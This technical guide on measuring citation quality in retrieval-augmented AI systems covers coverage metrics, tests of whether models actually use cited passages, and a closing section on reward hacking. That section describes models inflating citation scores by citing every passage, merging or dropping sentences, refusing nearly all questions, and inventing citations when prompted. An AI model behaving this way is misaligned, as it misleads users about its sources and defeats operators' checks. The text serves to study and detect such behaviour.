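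The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer has lower coverage than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1; in this example it is about 0.62. The operator should choose the threshold on one half of the labeled answers and test it on the other half, because a threshold usually performs better on the data used to choose it.

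If the operator labels extra low-coverage answers, they need to weight the results as they would for an unbalanced sample of verifier verdicts. Without weighting, a sample of 200 flagged answers and 200 that passed would make this rule seem to catch about 72% of the bad answers when it catches 30%.

Coverage is one of many signals an operator could test this way. In *Generate but Verify*, Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025) treat predicting whether retrieved passages support an answer as a separate task, with its own versions of precision and recall. They found that better predictions improved results in the applications that used them, for example to decide when to fall back on another response.

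### Why coverage may not predict support

#### Coverage is nearly complete everywhere

Newer models often cite almost everything. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, 11 of the 14 models attached a citation to at least 92% of their claims. DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3 all had coverage of 98.5%, but their quotes fully supported 72.0%, 59.2% and 33.1% of their claims, respectively. When coverage is this high, it hardly varies from one answer to the next, so it can't separate good answers from bad.

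The TREC tests show the same pattern. Upadhyay and colleagues list several systems that cited a source in every sentence. One of them scored 0.78 for support and another 0.06.

#### The link holds between systems but not between answers

Suppose a company runs two models and labels 500 answers from each. The better model gives 50 bad answers and the worse one gives 250. Coverage falls below 80% in 10% of the better model's answers and 70% of the worse model's, regardless of whether the answer is good. In the combined data, a rule that flags answers with coverage below 80% catches 180 of the 300 bad answers and flags 220 of the 700 good ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Within each model, the ratio is 1. The rule only helps identify which model wrote an answer, so it will be useless once the company retires the worse model.

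Most published comparisons are between systems, and their results conflict. Across Zhang and colleagues' 14 models, coverage has a correlation of 0.54 (calculated from their tables) with the share of quoted claims that are fully supported.

The link appears much weaker in the TREC 2024 scores. Thakur and colleagues divided each answer's support points by its number of cited sentences to get precision, and by its total number of sentences to get recall. Dividing a system's recall by its precision therefore gives its approximate coverage. Among the 42 best-scoring of the 45 systems, coverage and precision have a correlation of only about 0.1. The organizers' own GPT-4o system cited a source in about 61% of its sentences, yet its citations scored higher than those of most systems that cited a source in every sentence.

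Measures that check answers against their sources can also be reliable for ranking systems but not for scoring single answers. GPT-4o and human assessors ranked the TREC 2024 systems in a similar order (a rank correlation of at least 0.79), but their scores for individual answers often differed widely. An operator should therefore calculate the likelihood ratio separately for each model and configuration.

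#### Topic or length affects both

Coverage and support can fall together simply because some answers are longer. If each claim has a 5% chance of being unsupported, an answer with 4 claims has a 19% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance. Longer answers also tend to leave more statements uncited.

A fixed threshold also distorts the results, because it can flag a short answer that has fewer uncited sentences than a longer answer it passes. The 80% rule flags an answer with one uncited sentence out of three (67% coverage) but passes an answer with two out of ten (exactly 80%).

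Longer sentences can raise coverage while lowering support. Zhang and colleagues found that quotes fully supported 68.8% of Claude Sonnet 5's cited claims when the sentence had fewer than 25 words, but only 25.3% when it had 35 or more. For GPT-5.4, support fell less, from 81.0% to 72.1%. One marker can cover a sentence that contains several facts, so a model that writes such sentences can have high coverage and poor support. GPT-5.4 did better in every length group, so sentence length doesn't fully explain the difference between the two models.

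Topic can have the same effect as length. If a system has few documents about tax, its tax answers may have both fewer citations and more unsupported claims. Coverage and topic would then both predict support in the overall sample, but coverage might not help find the bad answers among those about tax, and its accuracy would change whenever users asked about tax more or less often. To detect this, the operator can rebuild the 1,000-answer table for each topic and length group. If the likelihood ratio drops to about 1 within the groups, coverage adds nothing to what the operator could learn from topic and length.

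### Citing while writing compared with citing afterwards

A change in how a system adds citations can also change what its coverage means. Saxena and colleagues compared four methods of generation-time citation with four of post-hoc citation:

- prompting without a retrieval step
- standard RAG
- models trained to cite (LongCite-8B while writing, CiteBART afterwards)
- more advanced methods that combine several steps

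CoT Citation, the advanced generation-time method, retrieves evidence and has the model reason step by step. CEG, the advanced post-hoc method, repeatedly retrieves evidence, then attaches and verifies citations. All the methods except CiteBART used a version of Llama 3.1.

Besides ALCE and FEVER, Saxena and colleagues used LongBench-Cite, which contains general questions with long source texts, and REASONS, which contains sentences from scientific papers. They adapted each dataset so that both approaches could use it. For ALCE and LongBench-Cite, for example, they gave the post-hoc methods a draft answer without citations.

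Their study measures correctness as an F1 score against a reference list of citations, so a source that supports the claim but isn't on the list counts as wrong. The table leaves out the trained models, which the researchers could run on only some of the datasets.

| Dataset and method | Coverage, while writing | Correctness, while writing | Coverage, afterwards | Correctness, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
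| ALCE, no retrieval | 27% | 13% | 78% | 88% |
| ALCE, RAG | 34% | 32% | 62% | 34% |
| ALCE, advanced | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite, no retrieval | 11% | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| LongBench-Cite, RAG | 58% | 17% | 78% | 9% |
| LongBench-Cite, advanced | 65% | 12% | 78% | 12% |
| REASONS, no retrieval | 95% | 2% | 95% | 3% |
| REASONS, RAG | 80% | 28% | 81% | 27% |
| REASONS, advanced | 97% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
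| FEVER, no retrieval | 50% | 27% | 75% | 21% |
| FEVER, RAG | 70% | 77% | 75% | 67% |
| FEVER, advanced | 27% | 94% | 74% | 77% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off, in which post-hoc citation gives more coverage and generation-time citation is more precise. For the advanced methods, this trade-off is clear only on FEVER. On ALCE, post-hoc citation had both higher coverage and higher correctness, and on REASONS the two approaches were almost equal.

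Coverage was a poor guide to correctness. Across the methods tested on each dataset, including the trained ones, the correlation between the two was 0.80 on ALCE and 0.58 on LongBench-Cite, but -0.07 on REASONS and -0.30 on FEVER. These correlations were calculated from the published tables and use only six or seven methods each, so their exact values mean little. But the change of sign is a good reason not to apply a rule from one kind of question to another. On REASONS, adding retrieval lowered coverage from 95% to about 80% while correctness rose roughly tenfold, so an operator watching only coverage would have thought the system had become worse.

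The paper has some inconsistencies. Its text gives the correctness of advanced post-hoc citation on FEVER as 75%, but its table gives 77%, which matches the precision and recall listed there. It also reports that retrieval improved results on all datasets, although post-hoc correctness on ALCE fell from 88% to 34% when the researchers added retrieval. Its definitions of recall and coverage are almost the same, yet one method on FEVER had 88% recall and 27% coverage. The coverage figures must depend on some further condition, so an operator can't compare them directly with a count of cited sentences.

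Two university library experts also checked 100 outputs for each combination of method and dataset. They found that the cited sources properly backed every claim in 78% of post-hoc outputs and 69% of generation-time outputs. Citations that were invented or outside the reference collection appeared in 37% and 41%, respectively. Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation for high-stakes uses, but at these error rates either approach would still need a support check.

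### Evidence from single answers

There is little direct evidence on whether coverage alone predicts support in individual answers. Most studies compare whole systems or test metrics that use the cited text. The audit of health answers that found no correlation compared support with medical quality rather than with coverage.

The closest study is by Xu and colleagues, who compared automatic citation metrics with human ratings, from 1 to 5, of the citations in 1,000 answers from four models. The table shows the correlations for three of the metrics. The last column excludes statements without a citation from both the metrics and the human ratings.

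| Metric | Single statements | Whole answers | Whole answers, cited statements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE's citation recall, judged by an entailment model | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| LongCite's citation recall, judged by GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| CiteEval's own metric | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A correlation of 0.22 means that ALCE's recall explains only about 5% of the variation in the human ratings. LongCite's version of citation precision had an even lower correlation, -0.04. This is partly because the human ratings also covered redundant citations and source quality, and because 62% of the ratings were the maximum of 5, which left little variation to predict.

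All three correlations fall when uncited statements are excluded, so some of the agreement between the metrics and people probably came from detecting missing citations, which a simple count can do as well. But the raters were told to mark down missing citations, so this suggests only that coverage correlates with people's views of citation quality. It doesn't show that uncited claims are more often unsupported.

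Ding and colleagues tested eight automatic scorers on claims that people had labeled for support. A standard entailment model was the best on one set of short claims, with an AUROC of 0.90, but fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, on a set of long answers. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, scored 0.69 on the short claims and 0.91 on the long answers. MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against sources, was more consistent but not the best on every dataset.

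The scorer with the best average on three datasets had, on average, an AUROC 0.17 lower on a fourth dataset than the best scorer for that dataset. Ding and colleagues conclude that operators should compare scorers on a representative, human-labeled sample of their own data. That advice applies even more to coverage, which is measured without reading the sources.

### What low coverage can still reveal

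Even where coverage doesn't predict support, a low coverage score can point to a fault in the system. The operator should look at the uncited sentences alongside the retrieval log to find the cause.

The search component may not have found the needed documents. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) measures citation recall as the share of the needed sources that the answer cites, and splits it into a retrieval part and a generation part. Suppose an answer needs five documents. If the search finds two and the model cites both, recall is 2/5 × 2/2, or 40%. If the search finds all five and the model cites two, recall is 5/5 × 2/5, which is also 40%. The split shows that the first system needs better search, while the second needs to cite more of what it finds. A live system has no list of needed sources, but labelers can write one for a small sample.

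Better search can improve citations. When Xu and colleagues gave models passages that included more of the relevant evidence, citation quality often rose, but removing irrelevant passages did not help.

Low coverage can also come from a broken citation format. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer. Its coverage was 50% when each citation counted only for the nearest claim, but 84% when each counted for the three claims before it. A large increase like this suggests that citations are misplaced, while a small one suggests that they are missing. Claude Haiku 4.5's coverage rose only from 75% to 79%, partly because it often ended with a summary that cited nothing.

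Finally, the model may have answered from its training data. If no retrieved passage supports an uncited claim, the model either drew the claim from training data or made it up. A sentence-level count detects such a claim only when the whole sentence has no citation.

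## Testing whether the model used the passage it cites

As in the Berlin example, a model can answer from memory and then cite a passage that supports the answer. A program that counts citations can't detect this if it examines only the answer and its sources, and neither can one that perfectly judges whether the sources support the answer.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found in *Cited but Unused* that counting citations reveals little about whether a model used the passages it cites. They identified claims that open models had produced from memory. In the four larger models they tested, 89% to 100% of these claims had a citation, compared with 93% to 98% of the claims that came from the retrieved passages.

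To test whether a model used the passage it cites, researchers have to change something, such as a passage or the model's internal state, and see whether the answer or its citations change.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a few copied words could attract a citation:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short phrase that had a citation, usually two to four tokens long, to the end of a different passage.
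3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

For example, a model answers that the emperor penguin is the world's biggest penguin. The researchers add the words "Emperor Penguin" to the end of another passage. Those words give no information about size, so a model that cites the passage because of them has probably matched words rather than looked for evidence.

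The model was Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter system that Cohere trained specifically for RAG. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia.

| Passage that received the phrase | Test cases | Model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 12% |
| Rated relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

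The model repeated the original phrase in only 63% to 70% of the reruns. Percentages such as the 12% for random passages (116 of 936) cover only the reruns where it did.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure comes from one model and from the kind of passage with the highest rate of unfaithful citations, but others have applied it more broadly. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for example, applies it to "current attributed RAG systems".

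### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and added a control. Some citations might change even without planted words, so they subtracted those:

attributable rate = P(model cites the altered passage | words planted) − P(model cites it | no words planted)

The researchers required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite a passage they had altered only by dropping its original citation. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article was still in its input.

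If the altered passage was retrieved but not cited, removing the planted words restores the original input. Khan and Bhuyan always had the model choose the most probable next token, so it repeated its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The control rate is therefore zero. They had to measure the control rate for random passages, because swapping in a new passage could affect the citations by itself. Without planted words, the models cited the random passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

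When an answer already cited a passage elsewhere, counting citations to it anywhere in the answer can give a badly wrong result. On Natural Questions, the model cited such a passage in 58 of 69 cases (84%) after planting, but in all 69 without planting. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the matching sentence, the rate was 13% with planting and zero without.

The table shows the attributable rates for retrieved passages that the model did not cite. The last three columns cover search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model.

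| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan describe the Qwen result as about one in seven citations on the three Wikipedia-based datasets. That matches the rates for Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the combined rate for all three is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and the researchers can't tell which of these differences explains its lower rate. A rate measured on one collection may therefore not hold for another.

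#### Training on correct answers

The three agents were trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. All three were rewarded for correct final answers, and R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on citations.

This training did not make citations harder to move. Only one of the 12 comparisons between an agent and the original model showed a statistically significant difference. In that comparison, the agent R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, with a rate 3.0 percentage points higher than the original model's (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8).

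The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, and seven points is half the original model's rate on Natural Questions. The interval for Search-R1 on that dataset runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so a large improvement remains possible. On RAGTruth, the original model's rate was 2.9%, so a seven-point improvement was impossible.

Khan and Bhuyan also gave the agents fixed passages, although the agents had been trained to search for their own. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model, so the two rates cover somewhat different questions. Still, the result gives operators no reason to assume that a model trained to answer correctly will also cite the passages it used. Training that also rewards citations could have a different effect.

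### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

Both figures come from Natural Questions and from passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. The older figure's missing control probably explains little of the gap, because the control for these passages is zero if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The gap also doesn't establish that the smaller model is four times as faithful.

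Wallat and colleagues calculated their 57% using only reruns in which the original phrase reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. If no citation moved in the reruns that Wallat and colleagues left out, that figure would fall to 36% to 40% of all cases. Khan and Bhuyan object to leaving cases out, because the chosen words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when no one had planted anything.

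Command R+ could also attach several citations to one phrase, while Qwen had to choose one. If Command R+ cited the altered passage and kept the original citation, the test would still count this as a failure. The studies also chose their phrases and passages differently. Wallat and colleagues copied the exact words to which Command R+ had attached a citation and planted them in passages that the model had rated relevant. Khan and Bhuyan took the four consecutive words with the most letters and planted them in any retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited.

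The tests measure how easily a phrase copied from the model's answer attracts a citation. Ordinary documents do not contain such phrases, so neither figure estimates how often ordinary citations are post-rationalized.

### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan concede that their result has another possible explanation. Their prompt instructs the model to use only the numbered passages. After planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the claim, so the model could be citing it because it is following the prompt. The researchers didn't check by hand how often this explanation applies.

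This explanation seems weak in the Heath Ledger case. The plot summary contains a fragment about Ledger but doesn't mention the film, while the article the model stopped citing supports the whole claim. The explanation is more plausible when the planted words contain most of the claim.

Even without this objection, the test shows only that the wording of a passage can determine the citation. A moved citation doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have read about Ledger in the article and then chosen the wrong marker. It also doesn't show that the first citation was unfaithful, because the model may have relied on the article in the first run. Finding out where the answer came from requires a different test.

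### Changing the fact in the documents

Abbas and colleagues changed facts in the passages instead of adding words. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages. If it gave the original one, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

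In one test, the altered passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1977 and cited three of those passages. In another test, the altered text dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model gave that date. The iPhone answer is false, but it shows that the model relied on its documents.

| Model | Claims from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% |
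| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% |

The rates depend heavily on how far the researchers changed the number. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years (the range used in the table), and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have read the passage, so the smallest changes give the best estimate.

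Leaving the old number anywhere in the input also distorts the result. At first, Abbas and colleagues forgot to change passage titles, so a model could read "2016" in a title above text that had been changed to 2029. Correcting this cut the rate for the same Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. The researchers left out the 19% to 24% of cases that gave no clear result.

In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model's answer included both the false number and the original, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages. Because the model often detected the false number, small, plausible changes are even more important when testing larger models.

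They also found that an entailment classifier could not distinguish claims made from memory from the other claims, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55. They argue that support checks must fail here because a model picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary answers, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate it. The researchers had removed the original number from every passage, so a claim of 1977 had no support in a passage that gave 1952, and a verifier that compared the numbers should have rejected the claim.

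Newer models may make fewer such errors. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) graded citations as unfaithful in 1.0% of answers from GPT-5.6 Luna and 1.8% from GLM-5.3-Flash. At rates this low, a few grading mistakes would matter. Most of the paper's prompts also required a fixed answer line, which can change how a model behaves.

### Looking inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it adds a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with a sentence of the same form about something else. They told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

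They then used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other. After the answer, the model could either open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a period. The researchers measured the difference between the model's scores for these two tokens and calculated how much of the change each patch restored:

restored share = (patched − irrelevant document) / (relevant document − irrelevant document)

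A result of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference for citing.

An early layer marked "Uganda" in the document, and the model carried that information to the same name in the question. Many components in the middle layers then affected whether the model cited the document. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citing behavior, but restoring a single component usually recovered only 10% to 30%. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model's decision to cite may be partly separate from how it finds the answer.

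Changing the strength of these components supports that view. When the researchers amplified them by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed. This raised citation coverage with almost no effect on the correctness of the answers. When they amplified the components across the whole dataset, the model also added some citations of irrelevant documents.

The study doesn't establish that answering and citing are separate, because the researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers. They used one small model and, for the main analysis, one short document at a time. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so the comparison can't show what the model would do with a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. This kind of analysis also requires access to the model's weights and many runs on closely matched questions, so an operator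 can't use it to check individual answers.

### Removing passages

Another approach removes parts of the input and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write the same statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, usually treat each sentence of the retrieved text as a separate source. Their method removes a random selection of sentences, has the model calculate the probability *p* of its original statement, and repeats this with other selections. It then fits a simple formula:

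log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *v*₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if it was removed. Its weight *w*₁ estimates how much that sentence raised the chance that the model would make the statement, and *b* is a constant. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting method sets most weights to zero, which greatly reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

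Testing which passages influenced an answer can identify a passage that the model misread, which a support check can't do if no passage supports the claim. It can also find malicious instructions in a retrieved page. When such instructions had changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

The method needs 32 to 256 extra passes through the model and access to the probabilities it assigns to words, which many commercial services don't provide. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for a related method, for example by substituting a smaller model, but the results then match the original model's less closely.

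To check only whether the cited text mattered, an operator can remove just that text and measure how much the statement's log probability drops. *SelfCite* (2025) calculates this drop as log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*), where *r* is the statement, *C* is the full context and *E* is the cited sentences. This takes one extra pass through the model.

An operator without access to probabilities can remove each document in turn and have the model answer again. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) did this for a question with ten documents, which takes about 11 runs including the original. They report that one of the cited documents had little influence, while seven uncited ones affected the output. But their threshold for calling a document influential depends on each question's median score, so about half of the documents will usually pass it, however small their effects.

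Removing a passage can also give a false result when another passage contains the same fact. If two of the bookshop's documents give the 30-day limit, the model can still find it after you remove either one. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested this on long documents with repeated facts. In 41% to 56% of cases, removing one copy made that copy seem unnecessary, although removing every copy changed the answer.

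If the model learned a fact in training, it may also give the same answer after the passage is removed, even if it used the passage the first time. Abbas and colleagues found that ContextCite did no better than chance (AUROC 0.51) at distinguishing claims based on the passages from claims based on the model's memory, though its developers did not design it for that task.

Asking the question without any documents doesn't show whether the model used the passage either. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the fact on its own. When the passages gave a different number, the model followed the passages for 191 of them. A model's ability to produce a fact without the passage is therefore weak evidence that it ignored the passage when it had one.

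| Method | What it can show | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Planting words | Whether a citation follows copied wording | One new answer per planted phrase |
| Changing a fact | Whether the answer follows the documents | One new answer per changed fact |
| Activation patching | Which parts of the model affect citing | The model's weights and many matched runs |
| ContextCite | Which sentences make a statement more likely | 32 to 256 passes and word probabilities |
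| Removing each document | Which documents change the answer or its citations | One new answer per document |

All methods that compare new answers also need a control run without changes, because many systems vary from one run to the next. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, had a GPT-5.4 agent write new answers from identical search results, and its decision whether to cite a given source changed in 15% of cases. Some citations could therefore change in a planting test on such a system even if the planted words had no effect.

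### When reliance matters

A support check is enough when readers only want to verify a claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) gives a formal reason: evidence that supports a statement would support it equally well if a different model had written the same words.

To fix a wrong answer, operators need to know what caused it. The bookshop's assistant promised refunds within three days, but its source, document 3, gives three to five working days. A support check finds this error but not its cause. If removing document 3 makes "three days" much less likely, the model probably misread that document, and clearer wording might help. If "three days" stays just as likely whichever document is removed, the figure may have come from the model's training, and rewriting document 3 would probably not help.

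Whether the model relied on a source also matters when people treat a citation as the reason for a decision. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested seven open models on legal questions. When told to name the legal authority behind their verdict, the models named the right one in 67% to 100% of cases. The researchers then replaced that authority with an unrelated one. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, the verdict changed in only 30% to 77% of cases.

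Part of that gap is legitimate, since the same facts can lead to the same verdict under two different laws. On one set of human rights cases, rewording the question alone changed 14% to 23% of verdicts, so some of the changes were probably unrelated to the law. Each comparison also used only about 30 cases per model. The results show that naming the right law is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it, but not how often the models ignored the law they named.

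For a company whose documents change, the most useful test is to change a fact and see whether the answers change too. The bookshop could make a test copy of its documents, change the return limit from 30 days to 28 wherever it appears, including titles, and ask the assistant about returns. If the answers still say 30 days, they will probably also be out of date after a real policy change.

Such a test needs more than a few questions. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), all five responses followed the changed source, but a system that fails 45% of the time could still plausibly pass five tests in a row. If 100 independent tests produced no failures, the operator could be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar questions is below about 3%.

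## How models learn to satisfy citation checks without better sourcing

An operator may find that citation coverage predicts support in a labeled sample, start requiring high coverage, and then find that coverage predicts support less well. This can happen through gaming, which means raising a measured score without improving what the score stands for. When a model learns to do this in training, researchers call it reward hacking. The model doesn't need to intend it. If answers with more citations score higher in training, whatever habit produces the extra citations becomes more common.

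The pressure to add citations can come from a prompt that demands them, people who rate cited answers higher, a training reward that counts citations, or a gate that sends an answer back until it has enough.

### One answer, gamed in several ways

Suppose a system retrieves five passages and writes six sentences, each with one claim. Four of the sentences have support, each from a single passage, and the other two have none. If the model cites the right passage for each of the four and leaves the other two uncited, coverage is 4 of 6, or 67%.

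If the model instead cites all five passages after every sentence, coverage rises to 100% and every citation resolves. But only 4 of the 30 citations support their sentence, so precision falls from 100% to 13%. Supported coverage stays at 4 of 6. The table shows this change and four others that raise the coverage of the same answer.

| Change to the answer | Coverage | Supported coverage | Precision | What exposes it |
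|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% | 100% | |
| Cite all five passages everywhere | 100% | 67% | 13% | Precision |
| Add four trivial sentences with correct citations | 80% | 80% | 100% | The share of claims that help answer the question |
| Merge each uncited sentence with a cited one | 100% | 50% | 50% | Supported coverage, counted by claim |
| Drop the two uncited sentences | 100% | 100% | 100% | Comparison with what the answer should contain |
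| Replace the answer with four copied sentences and cite them | 100% | 100% | 100% | Overlap with the source text, and the same comparison |

Citing everything can raise supported coverage. If the model would have picked the wrong passage for one of the four supported sentences, careful citing would score 3 of 6 and citing everything would still score 4 of 6. Verifier errors add to the advantage. Suppose a verifier checks one passage at a time and wrongly accepts 9% of passages that don't support the sentence. If its errors are independent, an unsupported sentence passes 9% of the time with one citation and 38% with five.

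Merging sentences can also inflate the score on a support check that works sentence by sentence. Two of the six factual sentences in the bookshop's answer had support. If the model merged the uncited claims about e-books and gift cards into the two sentences with bad citations, supported coverage would rise from 2 of 6 to 2 of 4. Supported coverage counted by claim would stay at 3 of 7.

Dropping uncited sentences improves an answer if the claims were wrong. But the warning that customers cannot return e-books may well be right, and some customers need it. Citation measures cannot detect that a useful warning is missing; that requires a list of what a good answer should contain, like the ones physicians wrote for the health questions. Citation measures also miss copying, so ALCE gave near-perfect citation scores to a system that returned the top search result word for word.

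A model can also avoid citation errors by refusing to answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained search agents with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they added a 0.05 reward for refusing, an agent that had not first practiced on example searches learned to refuse 99.9% of questions. Coverage is undefined for refusals, so a coverage check would not detect this behavior, but tracking the refusal rate would.

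### Prompts that ask for citations

A prompt can create this pressure without changing the model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested 15 open models on 900 questions about US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source.

Four of the models were base models, which have learned only to continue text. The other 11 had gone through post-training, later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. Each model answered every question under four prompts. One contained only the question, and another asked for at least two academic citations. A program looked up the citations in databases, and a language model with web search rechecked those the databases didn't confirm. The table gives the estimated share of answers with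 at least one invented citation.

| Models | Question alone | Prompt asks for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained | 35.2% | 74.9% |
| Base | 11.9% | 10.1% |

Three of the four base models fabricated less when the prompt asked for citations, largely because they stopped citing, so their low fabrication rates don't show that they cite carefully. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved much like a post-trained model. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

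A longer answer has room for more citations, so a third prompt called for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated 28 percentage points more often when prompted for citations than when prompted only for a thorough answer of that length.

Part of the increase is arithmetic. An answer counts as fabricated if even one of its citations is fake, so more citations give it more chances to fail. Naboulsi compared how strongly the request affected post-trained and base models. Adjusting for the number of citations cut the difference from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28 (1 would mean no difference). But the request also affects the number of citations, so the adjusted figure doesn't cleanly separate inventing sources from citing more.

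The fourth prompt included the statement that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation. With this prompt, 32% of answers from the first 12 models contained a citation, compared with 67% for the prompt with an instruction to cite. An operator who tracked only citation presence would have judged the more cautious prompt to be worse.

The exact percentages are uncertain. In a hand check of 150 citations, the combined pipeline caught 78% of the fakes, and 78% of the citations it flagged as fake were fake. Naboulsi did all the hand checks alone, and the judge's strictness drifted during the study. Only 12 of the 20 database-confirmed citations in the sample were correct, so Naboulsi also had the judge recheck thousands of such citations. Without that correction, the rate for post-trained models rises from 32% to 59%, which is a smaller increase but still a large one.

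#### No retrieval

None of these models had retrieval, so they could satisfy the request only by citing works they remembered or made up. A RAG system gives the model real documents to cite, and a check against the retrieval log catches citations to anything else.

Under the same pressure, a model with retrieval seems more likely to attach a real passage to a claim that the passage doesn't support. Naboulsi planned to count real works cited for the wrong claims, but the judge never used that label, so the study has no data on this error. Naboulsi also left retrieval to future work and tested no closed models. The result gives operators good reason to test a "cite every sentence" instruction before adopting it, but it doesn't show how the instruction would affect a RAG system.

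### Do training rewards cause the fabrication?

Reward hacking would explain the results. If raters or reward models give higher scores to answers that look well sourced, and nobody opens the sources, a fake citation raises the score as much as a real one. A model trained on those scores would learn to produce citations whether or not it has a source.

Results from the stages of post-training only partly support this. Naboulsi had versions of the first 12 models from each stage. After the first stage, in which a model imitates example answers, the odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times the base model's. They rose to 17 times the base model's after preference training, where the model learns from comparisons of better and worse answers, and stayed there in the final version. Most of the increase therefore came before any stage that rewards the model for its own answers. Rewards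 could still have contributed indirectly if the example answers came from models that had already learned from ratings.

Before collecting any data, Naboulsi also registered a more specific prediction that, if rewards drive fabrication, post-training should increase it most on questions with obscure sources, which a model is unlikely to remember but could plausibly fake. Post-training raised fabrication broadly, but the first 12 models showed no significant sign of a larger increase on these questions. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with those models. With 15 models the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction (an odds ratio of 0.93 per stage, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.01).

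#### A judge that sees only the surface

Naboulsi also built a simple judge to stand in for a careless rater. It scored answers on the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and publication venues looked, but not on whether the sources existed. Naboulsi trained the judge on one family of models and tested it on 3,600 pairs of answers from another, each pairing a base model's answer with one from its post-trained version. The judge scored the post-trained answer higher in 86% of pairs.

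Among the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, that preference fell to 52%. Naboulsi concludes that the judge rewarded the number of citations and that plausible-looking details added almost nothing.

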